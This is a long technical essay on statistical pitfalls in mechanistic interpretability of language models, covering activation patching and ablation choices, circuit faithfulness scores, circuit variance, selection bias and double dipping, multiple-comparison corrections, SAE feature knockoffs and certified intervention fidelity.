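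Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another name or subject. In GPT-2 XL, noise made factual recall look concentrated in MLPs around layer 16, with a peak two to five times higher than after a subject swap. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. In the IOI task, for example, restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap, but only about half after noise. They recommend swapping names or subjects where possible.

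### The direction of patching

ACDC uses noising, so it has trouble with components that can replace each other, while denoising has trouble with components that only work together. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the two to recover both types of structure.

Denoising can also make a late component look sufficient. In an invented example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean output restores the prediction, because the neuron computed that output in the clean run, after the head had copied "Nobel". Restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. A denoising sweep would therefore find only the neuron, while a noising sweep would find both.

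### The type of ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that changing the type of ablation can change which circuit is correct. The paper uses a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of the transformer's edges carries only the positions of the characters. These are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another input has no effect, and the edge seems unnecessary. Zeroing the edge removes the position information, and the transformer fails.

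Conmy and colleagues searched for this model's circuit by patching in activations from other inputs, but they judged the results against the zero-ablation circuit. Their algorithms appeared to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both the search and the reference circuit, all three algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information that the model needs, while spoofing inserts misleading information, for example by making the model treat one sentence as another. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. To minimise spoofing, they proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the component's activation with the constant that does the least harm on average:

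$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a),\, M(x))\bigr]$$

Here *M(x; a)* is the model's output on input *x* with the component fixed at *a*, and the loss measures how far that output is from the normal output. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent.

Zero and *a*\* are both constants, so neither contains information about the particular input. If zeroing a component does more damage than fixing it at *a*\*, the extra damage must therefore come from spoofing. For the median head or MLP on IOI, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as using the mean, and 18% as much as using a random other input. Its ranking of components had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from matched-sentence patching, compared with about 0.83 for the mean and for random inputs.

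This is good evidence that other ablations exaggerate importance, but optimal ablation can miss some kinds of importance. If a component always signals to later layers that a name comes next, optimal ablation misses it because a constant can provide the same signal. Patching between two sentences that both call for a name misses it too. That is reasonable when studying how the model chooses between two names, but not when studying why it outputs a name at all.

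### Scoring the finished circuit

The same choices affect the faithfulness score that researchers use to judge a finished circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They rescored Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which originally recovered 87% of the logit difference. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100%. Ablating with activations from another prompt instead of the mean lowered it, as did ablating at every token position.

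The score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. On some real prompts, the score reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

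Mueller and colleagues responded to this problem in their 2025 benchmark by fixing the replacement prompt for each example and splitting faithfulness into two measures. Both are based on the share of the logit difference that a circuit recovers at a range of circuit sizes. The first rewards a higher share, while the second penalises any distance from 100%. A circuit that reaches 130% because it leaves out harmful heads therefore scores well on the first measure but is penalised on the second. The benchmark makes methods easier to compare, but researchers must still decide whether they want the components that help with a task or all those that affect it.

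### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A search may find several circuits, and the researcher then has to choose one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of equal size is also the better one. They ran four search methods 30 times each on four tasks, including IOI and year ranges, in pretrained language models.

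For each circuit, they measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. They then used 100 held-out prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, on the year-range task, how often it gave a valid year. In both tests, they replaced the activations of the excluded parts with activations from other prompts. The worse circuit in a pair is the one that scored lower on the held-out prompts. The table shows how often the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness, and how much lower its held-out score was in those cases.

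| Search method | Pairs where faithfulness preferred the worse circuit | Average difference in held-out score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Learned mask | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The differences behind these rates are small, which makes the rates less alarming. Geng and colleagues tested each held-out prompt with three sets of replacement activations, so on IOI one percentage point corresponds to three answers out of 300. They set no minimum difference for this comparison, so some of the reversals are probably noise. KL divergence measures the whole distribution of predictions, while the held-out test scores only the final answer, so the two could reasonably rank nearly equal circuits differently.

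A second experiment shows that the problem becomes serious when the replacement activations are zeros. Geng and colleagues took published circuits for the same four tasks and swapped some of their components for others, keeping the size the same, which produced about 50,500 pairs of circuits. With replacement activations from other prompts, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was at least five points worse on the held-out test in 333 pairs, or 0.7%. With zeros, this happened in 10,607 pairs, or 21%. Part of this gap may come from the held-out test, which always used activations from other prompts and so favoured faithfulness scores that did the same.

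Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion, in which the parts of a circuit receive unusual inputs during the test because the researcher has replaced everything around them. To check this, they took 100 pairs of circuits from the search experiments (including some on artificial models) in which the worse circuit had ranked as more faithful on both sets of prompts. They restored the full model's original signals on some of the excluded connections and scored the circuits again. In 96 pairs, at least one such restoration made the better circuit rank as more faithful on both sets.

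This shows that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It's weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because the search tried up to 50 random restorations per pair and only one had to work. Measuring how often the same search overturns a correct ranking would provide a useful comparison.

The held-out score is also a limited standard. It measures whether a circuit gives the same answers as the model, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could do this without using the model's mechanism. On the Python documentation task, even the published circuit matched the full model only 34% of the time.

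### Where patching works and where editing works

Some researchers use patching to decide where to change a model permanently. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layers that patching identifies are the best ones to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly.

Researchers used causal tracing to locate each fact in the model. They added noise to the fact's subject, restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a specified false answer. ROME's developers had chosen which layer to edit partly from average tracing results.

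Tracing effects barely predicted editing success, though they should if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The choice of layer probably explains so much of that variation mainly because edits in the last layer failed. The same result still supports the broader conclusion that when an edit works at almost any layer, the largest tracing effect does not identify the right layer to edit.

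Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that were closer to tracing. In the closest one, the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing effects did correlate with editing success on this task, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) addresses the reverse question, which matters because researchers often check a claimed location by editing it. The ROME results suggest that a successful edit is weak evidence for the location unless edits elsewhere fail.

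Exact patching measures the effect of a specific replacement on a specific metric and set of prompts, without approximation error. Suppose that replacing one head's output with its value from a matched sentence, and recomputing everything downstream, lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.4 over 500 prompts. The effect on new prompts may be smaller, especially if the researcher picked the head because it scored well on those 500.

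## Measuring an effect on the data that chose the target

Selection-induced overfitting is the inflation of a measured effect that occurs when researchers use the same prompts to choose the target and to measure the effect. Exact patching doesn't prevent it, because which head ranks first depends partly on chance in the sample of prompts. Measuring the effect again on new prompts removes this bias, provided they are independent of the prompts used to choose the target.

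### Why the largest measured effect is too large

A network gives the same output every time it runs on the same prompt, so the noise here comes from which prompts the researcher happened to use. Let $m_i$ be the average effect of patching head *i* over all the prompts the researcher could have drawn, and $\hat m_i$ the average over the prompts in the sample. Then

$$\hat m_i = m_i + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the sampling error. Its typical size is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If a head's effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.1.

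A head can rank first because its true effect is large or because the error in its measured effect is large and positive. Choosing the top head favours both, so its error is positive on average, whereas the error for a head chosen in advance is zero on average.

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects some behaviour, each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of 144 such errors averages about 2.6 standard errors, so the top head will have a measured effect of about 0.26. That would look convincing if it were the only head measured. On new prompts, the same head's measured effect will average zero.

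If one of the heads instead has a true effect of 0.2, at least one of the 143 others will outrank it about 72% of the time. In the remaining 28% of cases, that head ranks first, but its measured effect is still too high, at 0.31 on average. Over many repetitions of the study, the top head's measured effect would average 0.28 and its true effect 0.06.

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. If no candidate has a real effect, the largest measurement averages 0.15 for 10 candidates, 0.26 for 144, and 0.41 for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. The number of prompts matters more, because using a quarter as many doubles the standard error and all these figures.

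The bias is also larger when several heads have similar true effects. If one head has a true effect of 0.8 and the rest have none, it will be selected whatever its error, so its measured effect is unbiased. If two heads both have a true effect of 0.5, the selected head's measured effect averages 0.56, because the head with the higher error is selected. In practice, researchers test all heads on the same prompts, so the heads share some of their errors. An error that raises every head's score equally doesn't affect the ranking, which makes the bias smaller than in these examples.

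Measuring the effect on new prompts removes the bias, because the errors in those measurements are unrelated to the choice of target, but it doesn't improve the choice. In the example with one real head, the researcher would still pick a wrong head 72% of the time, but would then usually find that its effect disappeared on the new prompts.

### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued publicly about this problem in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, and researchers usually select only a few to study in detail. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues used the term "double dipping" for selecting voxels and then analysing them with the same data. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading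 journals in 2008, though they did not think the main claims of all 57 were wrong.

One of their examples used scans of people looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant, depending on the task. Kriegeskorte and colleagues first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. They split the data only after this selection, training a classifier on half of the scanning runs and testing it on the other half. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

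They then replaced the brain data with random numbers and got equivalent results. When they repeated the analysis with voxels chosen from separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object. The object effect was therefore real but exaggerated, and the task effect was spurious. Dividing the data had not helped the first time because the test half had already influenced the choice of voxels.

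*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) examined studies that reported correlations, often above 0.8, between brain activity and traits such as anxiety. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated the correlations, and got answers for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had picked voxels whose activity correlated strongly with the trait, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. To show what this can produce, Vul and colleagues compared ten days of temperature readings from an Alaskan weather station with 3,315 stocks. They kept only the stocks that correlated strongly with the temperatures, and the average correlation among those was −0.87.

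Critics disputed how much this mattered. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), by Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, defended searching the whole brain for correlations as a valid, single-step test of where they exist. Using the survey's own data, it estimated the inflation at only about 0.12. In *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), Yarkoni agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. In the earlier example, if a study reports only heads with a measured effect above a threshold of 0.3, it can report a head with a true effect of 0.2 only when it overestimates that effect by more than half.

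In their *Reply to comments* (2009), Vul and colleagues noted that even their critics accepted that selected correlations are too high. They rejected the figure of 0.12, which came from comparing one group of studies with a different group. In the only reanalysis they knew of, a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 when recalculated with separate data, so brain activity explained about 31% of the variation between people instead of 66%. This one case shows that the inflation can be large, but not how large it typically is.

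The fMRI studies in the survey had an average of 18 participants, while a researcher studying a language model can often generate thousands of prompts. The same selection procedure should therefore bias the measured effect less in interpretability research, unless effects vary greatly between prompts.

### How much effects vary in language models

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in their paper *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They patched the edges of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, on IOI and the year-range task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. When they estimated the same effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

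These figures describe single prompts, and averaging over prompts reduces the noise quickly. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the effect, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10%. Errors of this size will rarely change the order of two edges if one has twice the effect of the other, but they can easily reorder edges whose effects differ by a few percent, and a circuit's cut-off often falls among such edges.

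Méloux and colleagues also tested how much whole circuits change. They used integrated gradients to find circuits for IOI, subject-verb agreement and year ranges in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To imitate new samples, they repeated the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, about the same as for two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges.

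Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped more, averaging 0.790, or about 88 shared edges out of 100. This is odd, because the bootstrap is supposed to approximate drawing new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the specific edges, but newly generated datasets contain sampling noise too. The bootstrap figure may therefore exaggerate how much circuits would change in a replication.

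Some of the circuits were also very small. When Méloux and colleagues compared search settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the IOI circuits had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Two seven-edge circuits that differ by a single edge have an overlap of only 0.75, which is below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. And if a circuit doesn't reproduce the behaviour, its instability is weak evidence about circuits that do.

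*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when the researcher draws new prompts of the same kind. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the prompts express the same task in different words. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt.

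To measure resampling variance, they drew four separate sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the four resulting circuits. They attribute part of the variation to integrated gradients, which treats every step along its path as equally important. Their alternative, based on a quantity called conductance, weights each slope by how far the activation moved in that step:

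$$\text{integrated gradients} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,\bigl(a^{k+1} - a^k\bigr)$$

Here $a^k$ is the activation at point *k* of the path and $g_k$ is the slope of the metric there. Suppose an activation moves from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, with slopes of 2 and 0. Integrated gradients gives 1.0, while conductance gives 1.8 because nearly all the movement happened where the slope was steep. In four models, circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with integrated gradients and were about as faithful. A better estimator can therefore remove some of the noise without extra prompts.

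Variance from rephrasing is harder to reduce. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from several templates, fixed sentence patterns with slots for different words. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Méloux and colleagues found a much smaller effect, with an average overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing. However, they averaged scores over a dataset before building each circuit, which may hide differences between prompts, and they did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

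Wu, Tonin and Cevher consider sample-wise variance mostly harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as the distance between a circuit's faithfulness score and its ideal value of 1. Unfaithfulness reached about 20 on one prompt, while most prompts with the same template scored well. The faithfulness score divides by the full model's effect, and the extreme scores came mainly from prompts where that effect was close to zero. This probably explains Miller and colleagues' extreme scores too. Before the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts with large effects. If a researcher ranked components by an average of such ratios, a few prompts with near-zero effects would dominate the ranking.

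### Two studies that separate their data

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that help a model prefer true answers to false ones. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to expose false answers, and split it in half, citing Vul and colleagues as the reason. They used the first half to select neurons whose gradient scores favoured the true answer on many questions, and the second half to test whether each selected neuron's score still favoured the true answer on average.

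This protects the statistical test, but apparently not the main result. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, setting 37 neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%. Li and colleagues seem to have measured this drop on the whole dataset, including questions used to choose the neurons. They also adjusted the selection cut-off by hand for each model, after seeing that very strict cut-offs left too few neurons to affect performance. Overfitting is unlikely to explain a drop of 19 points, but it may have added to it. Accuracy also fell on two other sets of questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, which is better evidence because neither was used in the selection.

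Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, separated their data more thoroughly. They studied Pythia models early in training, when the models do worse than chance on IOI because they favour the repeated name. To find the heads responsible, they gave four sets of prompts different jobs:

1. On the selection set, they replaced each head's output in turn. They kept a head if this raised both the probability of the right name and its lead over two wrong ones.
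2. On a validation set, they ranked the remaining heads by effect, then fixed the list. It had 21 of the 144 heads in the 160-million-parameter model.
3. On a third set, in which no name was repeated, they calculated each head's average output to use as its replacement.
4. On the evaluation set, they replaced the outputs of all the listed heads together and measured the change.

The last two sets shared no names or sentence templates. The third set matters because a replacement calculated from the evaluation prompts could contain information about them.

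In the 160-million-parameter model, the replacement raised the logit difference by 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.13. The effects in the two larger models were 0.29 and 0.38, and both intervals were above zero. To calculate the intervals, Dahiya and Blondin resampled templates first and then prompts within each template, which accounts for similarity among prompts that share a template. The intervals are still rough, because each of these three models had only three groups of templates.

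The effect was measured for the whole set of heads, so it doesn't show that every head in the set contributes. The first step kept any head whose replacement had a positive effect, however small, on both measures, so a head with no real effect could pass by chance. The later steps keep such heads from inflating the result but don't identify them.

Dahiya and Blondin took the same precaution when choosing a training checkpoint. They studied the one with the lowest accuracy, and the lowest of many noisy scores is biased downwards for the same reason that the highest is biased upwards. They therefore chose the checkpoint using one set of names and evaluated it using another. The same checkpoint had the lowest accuracy on both sets.

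### What a split does not fix

Random splitting doesn't help with errors that both halves share. Suppose each head's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a dataset uses four templates. Averaging over the four leaves an error of about 0.05 per head, however many prompts the researcher generates. If both halves use the same templates, this error is the same in both. Among 144 heads whose true average effect is zero, the top one would show an effect of about 0.13 in each half, and the agreement would look like a successful replication. Results from Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest that differences between templates can be large, so researchers making a claim about a task should put different templates in each half.

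The protection also disappears if a researcher gets a disappointing result on the held-out half and then tests another head on it. With 100 prompts in total and the same variation as before, each half gives a standard error of 0.14. If the researcher tests five heads on the held-out half, none of which has a real effect, and reports the largest estimate, that estimate will average 0.16. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow any amount of exploration in the first half, as long as nothing learned from the second half prompts more exploration. Readers can't easily verify this from a published paper, because they see only the final attempt.

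A bias in the score will also appear in both halves of the data. For example, the error in a gradient estimate for a given attention head tends to persist across sets of prompts. The held-out measurement should therefore use exact patching, even if the selection used gradients.

### The cost of splitting a small dataset

When a program can generate prompts, as with IOI, getting separate data for choosing the target and measuring its effect takes only some computation. With a fixed dataset such as TruthfulQA, every question used to measure an effect leaves one fewer for choosing the target. In the example with one real head among 144, using only half of the 100 prompts for selection lowers the chance of picking the right head from 28% to 13%. The effect estimated on the other 50 prompts is unbiased but less precise. Its standard error is 0.14, so a true effect of 0.2 is only 1.4 standard errors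 from zero.

Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The researcher divides 790 questions into five parts of 158, selects a target using four of them, measures its effect on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection must be redone from scratch in each round. The researcher may then select different heads in different rounds, in which case the average effect measures how well the selection procedure works rather than what any particular head does.

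The researcher could also test a shortlist on the second half of the prompts instead of a single winner. With 50 prompts for selection, the real head would rank in the top ten just under half of the time, but first only 13% of the time. Testing ten heads would give the researcher ten chances to mistake noise for an effect, so each head would need a stricter test.

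## Screening thousands of candidates: multiple comparisons

The more candidates a researcher screens, the stricter the test should be. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as strong as the observed one if the candidate has no link to the behaviour. A researcher who counts every p-value below 0.05 as a finding accepts a 5% chance of a false positive on each unrelated candidate. If an SAE has 32,768 features and none is related to the behaviour, this rule will produce about 1,640 false positives. If 100 features are related and the test detects 80 of them, there will be about 1,710 findings, of which about 95% are false.

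In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Some voxels appeared to respond because the neuroscientists had not corrected for the number of voxels they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the experiment on a language model with random weights. Across 300 film-review sentences, some directions in the model's activations correlated significantly, at the 5% level, with whether the review was positive. These correlations were each weak, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.

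### Two error rates and two corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the findings, counting the share as zero when there are no findings.

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate. With *m* tests and an accepted error rate α, it keeps only candidates with a p-value of at most α/*m*. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

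$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{m},$$

and keeps that candidate and every candidate above it. Here are both procedures on five invented p-values, with α = 0.05:

| Feature | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | keep | 0.01 | keep |
| B | 0.023 | 0.01 | drop | 0.02 | keep |
| C | 0.028 | 0.01 | drop | 0.03 | keep |
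| D | 0.045 | 0.01 | drop | 0.04 | drop |
| E | 0.300 | 0.01 | drop | 0.05 | drop |

With no correction, the researcher would keep A, B, C and D. Feature B misses its own cut-off, but Benjamini-Hochberg keeps it because C, which has a larger p-value, passes. Five unrelated features would produce an average of 5 × 0.028 = 0.14 p-values as small as C's. Dividing 0.14 by the three findings, A, B and C, gives an estimated false share of about 4.7%.

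With 32,768 features, Bonferroni requires an estimated effect about 4.8 standard errors from zero. If Benjamini-Hochberg keeps 100 features, its cut-off is about 3.8 standard errors. A feature whose true effect is four standard errors would pass the Bonferroni cut-off 21% of the time and the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off 58% of the time.

The guarantee on the false discovery rate applies to the whole list. Suppose a list of 100 findings contains ten false ones, and a researcher writes about the ten with the most surprising descriptions. Most of those ten could be false, because features unrelated to the behaviour may well have the most surprising descriptions.

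A stricter cut-off can also be less cautious. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested published circuits for unnecessary edges. Their null hypothesis was that an edge matters, meaning that removing it usually changes the score more than removing a randomly added edge. Rejecting the null marks the edge as unnecessary, so the Bonferroni correction, which makes rejection harder, makes it easier for a circuit to pass. The circuits for IOI and year ranges still failed. About 20% of the edges in the first and 50% in the second could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

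### When features depend on each other

SAE features often fire together, so their tests are not independent. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 32,768 features are copies of a single unrelated one. Without correction, studies would still average about 1,640 false positives, but 95% of them would find none and 5% would find all 32,768.

Bonferroni is valid under any dependence between tests, because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. However, it loses power when features duplicate each other. If 1,000 features are really 100 distinct features that each appear ten times, dividing α by 100 would be enough, but Bonferroni divides it by 1,000.

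*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which applies Benjamini-Hochberg to clusters of neurons, states that the procedure relies on independence, but the guarantee also holds for some kinds of positive dependence. If the tests are all identical copies of one another, the false discovery rate is still 5%, although the false share in any one study is either 0% or 100%. For arbitrary dependence among *m* tests run at level α, the proven limit on the rate is α multiplied by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*m*, which is about 11α for 32,768 tests. To guarantee a rate of 5% under any dependence, a researcher with that many tests would have to run the procedure at about 0.46%.

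### Knockoffs for SAE features

Knockoffs are decoy variables that control the false discovery rate without p-values. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to SAE features from Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method has four steps:

1. Build a decoy for each feature from the activations alone, without using the labels. Swapping any feature with its decoy must leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged, so a decoy has to correlate with the other features exactly as its original does.
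2. Fit one classifier that predicts the label from all the features and all the decoys. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
3. Subtract the size of each decoy's weight from the size of its original's weight: $W_j = |w_j| - |\tilde w_j|$.
4. For a target rate *q*, find the smallest threshold *t* that satisfies the condition below, and keep every feature with $W_j \ge t$.

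$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

A feature that adds nothing to the others is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of features at −*t* or below therefore estimates how many of those at *t* or above are false. The estimated false share adds one to the count at −*t* or below, then divides by the count at *t* or above. Suppose 60 features score at least 0.1 and eight score −0.1 or lower. The estimated false share is (8 + 1)/60, or 15%, which is too high for a 10% target. If 40 features score at least 0.2 and three score −0.2 or lower, the share is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%, which meets the target.

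With a 10% target, Enkhbayar kept 129 of 512 features, at a threshold of 0.158. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of highly active features encode sentiment-relevant information and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The evidence for both claims is weaker than it sounds.

The SAE has 32,768 features. Enkhbayar tested only the 512 with the highest average activation, so that sentences would far outnumber features. This filter didn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test. But it left 98% of the features untested, and some of those may matter. The feature with the third-highest score in the study fired on only 5% of sentences, and a filter based on average activation tends to remove features like that.

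The decoys come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) model of the activations, so they are almost never exactly zero, while SAE features are zero on most inputs. Swapping the two therefore changes the distribution, but the guarantee in step 4 requires that it stay the same. It is unclear how much this matters here, but *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that in large-scale testing, even a seemingly negligible error in the null distribution can change the results substantially.

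An unselected feature isn't necessarily noise, either. The method tests whether a feature adds information beyond what the others provide, so if two features carry exactly the same information about sentiment, neither adds anything and the method may drop both. Judging by Enkhbayar's own figures, the threshold seems to have missed some real signal. Features that add nothing should score above and below zero equally often, but 332 scores were positive and only 180 were not. If the method's assumptions hold, this excess implies that at least about 150 features carried information, more than the 129 selected.

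Enkhbayar also reports that the selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average size of the others' scores. Some gap is inevitable because the features were selected using the same scores. Even if the scores were normally distributed noise, the top quarter would average about twice the size of the rest. The decoys are also random, and the study used only one random seed, so it doesn't show how many of the 129 would be selected with a different set of decoys.

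Even a perfect run would show only association, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, because the labels describe the reviews and the analysis doesn't use Pythia's own output. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between association and causal effect. They used Benjamini-Hochberg to choose their FDFI features, and steering those features had much smaller effects than the probes implied.

### Certifying an effect while watching the results

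*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies error control to the interventions themselves. The researcher first declares a population of inputs, a population of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest is the average score over both populations.

The choice of interventions can matter a great deal. In one test, Asiaee compared a small digit-recognition network with a simplified version of it while swapping in internal values from other images. The two networks agreed 98% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 56% of the time when the chance was 50%.

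The second part of the method is for researchers who check results as they come in. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who checks it at ten evenly spaced points has about a 19% chance of seeing it exclude the true value at least once, and may stop there. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any time.

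A simple version gives the *n*th interval an error allowance of $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These allowances add up to δ, the total accepted error, and the interval extends

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the average. After 2,000 samples with δ = 0.05, this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same type of interval at a fixed sample size.

Asiaee's preferred version is much narrower when scores vary little. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the true average is higher than some value *m*. After each score *B*, the money is multiplied by 1 + λ(*B* − *m*), where λ is the size of the bet. If *m* is the true average, the game is fair and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the researcher can rule out *m* if it does. Suppose every score is 0.97 and λ is 0.5, the largest bet Asiaee allows. Against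 *m* = 0.90, the money grows by 3.5% per sample and passes 20 units after 88 samples.

This is close to what happened on IOI. Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small to their clean-prompt values on corrupted prompts and measured how much of the logit difference returned. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. Certifying recovery of at least 0.90 took 110 samples for the smallest set, the three Name Movers, and 102 for the largest. Certifying at least 0.95 took 840 samples for the smallest set and 357 for the largest.

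These certificates are precise but narrow in scope. Denoising can make late heads look sufficient, so high recovery for three Name Movers doesn't show that those three heads do the whole task. The score also counts any recovery below 0% as 0% and any above 100% as 100%. If a patch recovered 60% on half of the prompts and 140% on the rest, the unclipped average would be 100%, but the certified quantity would be 80%.

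Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee's method draws some interventions from the declared population and the rest from wherever the researcher chooses, then reweights the scores. Suppose the population is half type A, which never fails, and half type B, which fails 10% of the time, so the true failure rate is 5%. If 30% of the draws are aimed at B and the rest come from the population, B makes up 65% of the sample and the unweighted failure rate is 6.5%. Multiplying each B score by 0.50/0.65 and each A score by 0.50/0.35 brings the average back to 5%. In Asiaee's comparisons, however, plain random sampling needed the fewest samples at the median, both to certify high agreement and to show that agreement was low, though each comparison used only five random seeds.

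When a researcher scans *K* candidates and reports the best, Asiaee's simplest correction is to give each candidate an error allowance of δ/*K*. In the betting example, scanning all 144 heads would raise the target from 20 units to 2,880 and the number of samples from 88 to 232. The number of samples therefore grows slowly with the number of candidates. Asiaee doesn't mention such a division for the IOI results, so each certificate is best read as a separate 95% claim.

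Asiaee also used the digit network to check how often the intervals contained the true value, with 500 runs per setting. In the hardest setting, Asiaee checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen in advance.

| Nominal coverage | Lowest observed coverage, betting version |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 93.0% |
| 95% | 96.6% |
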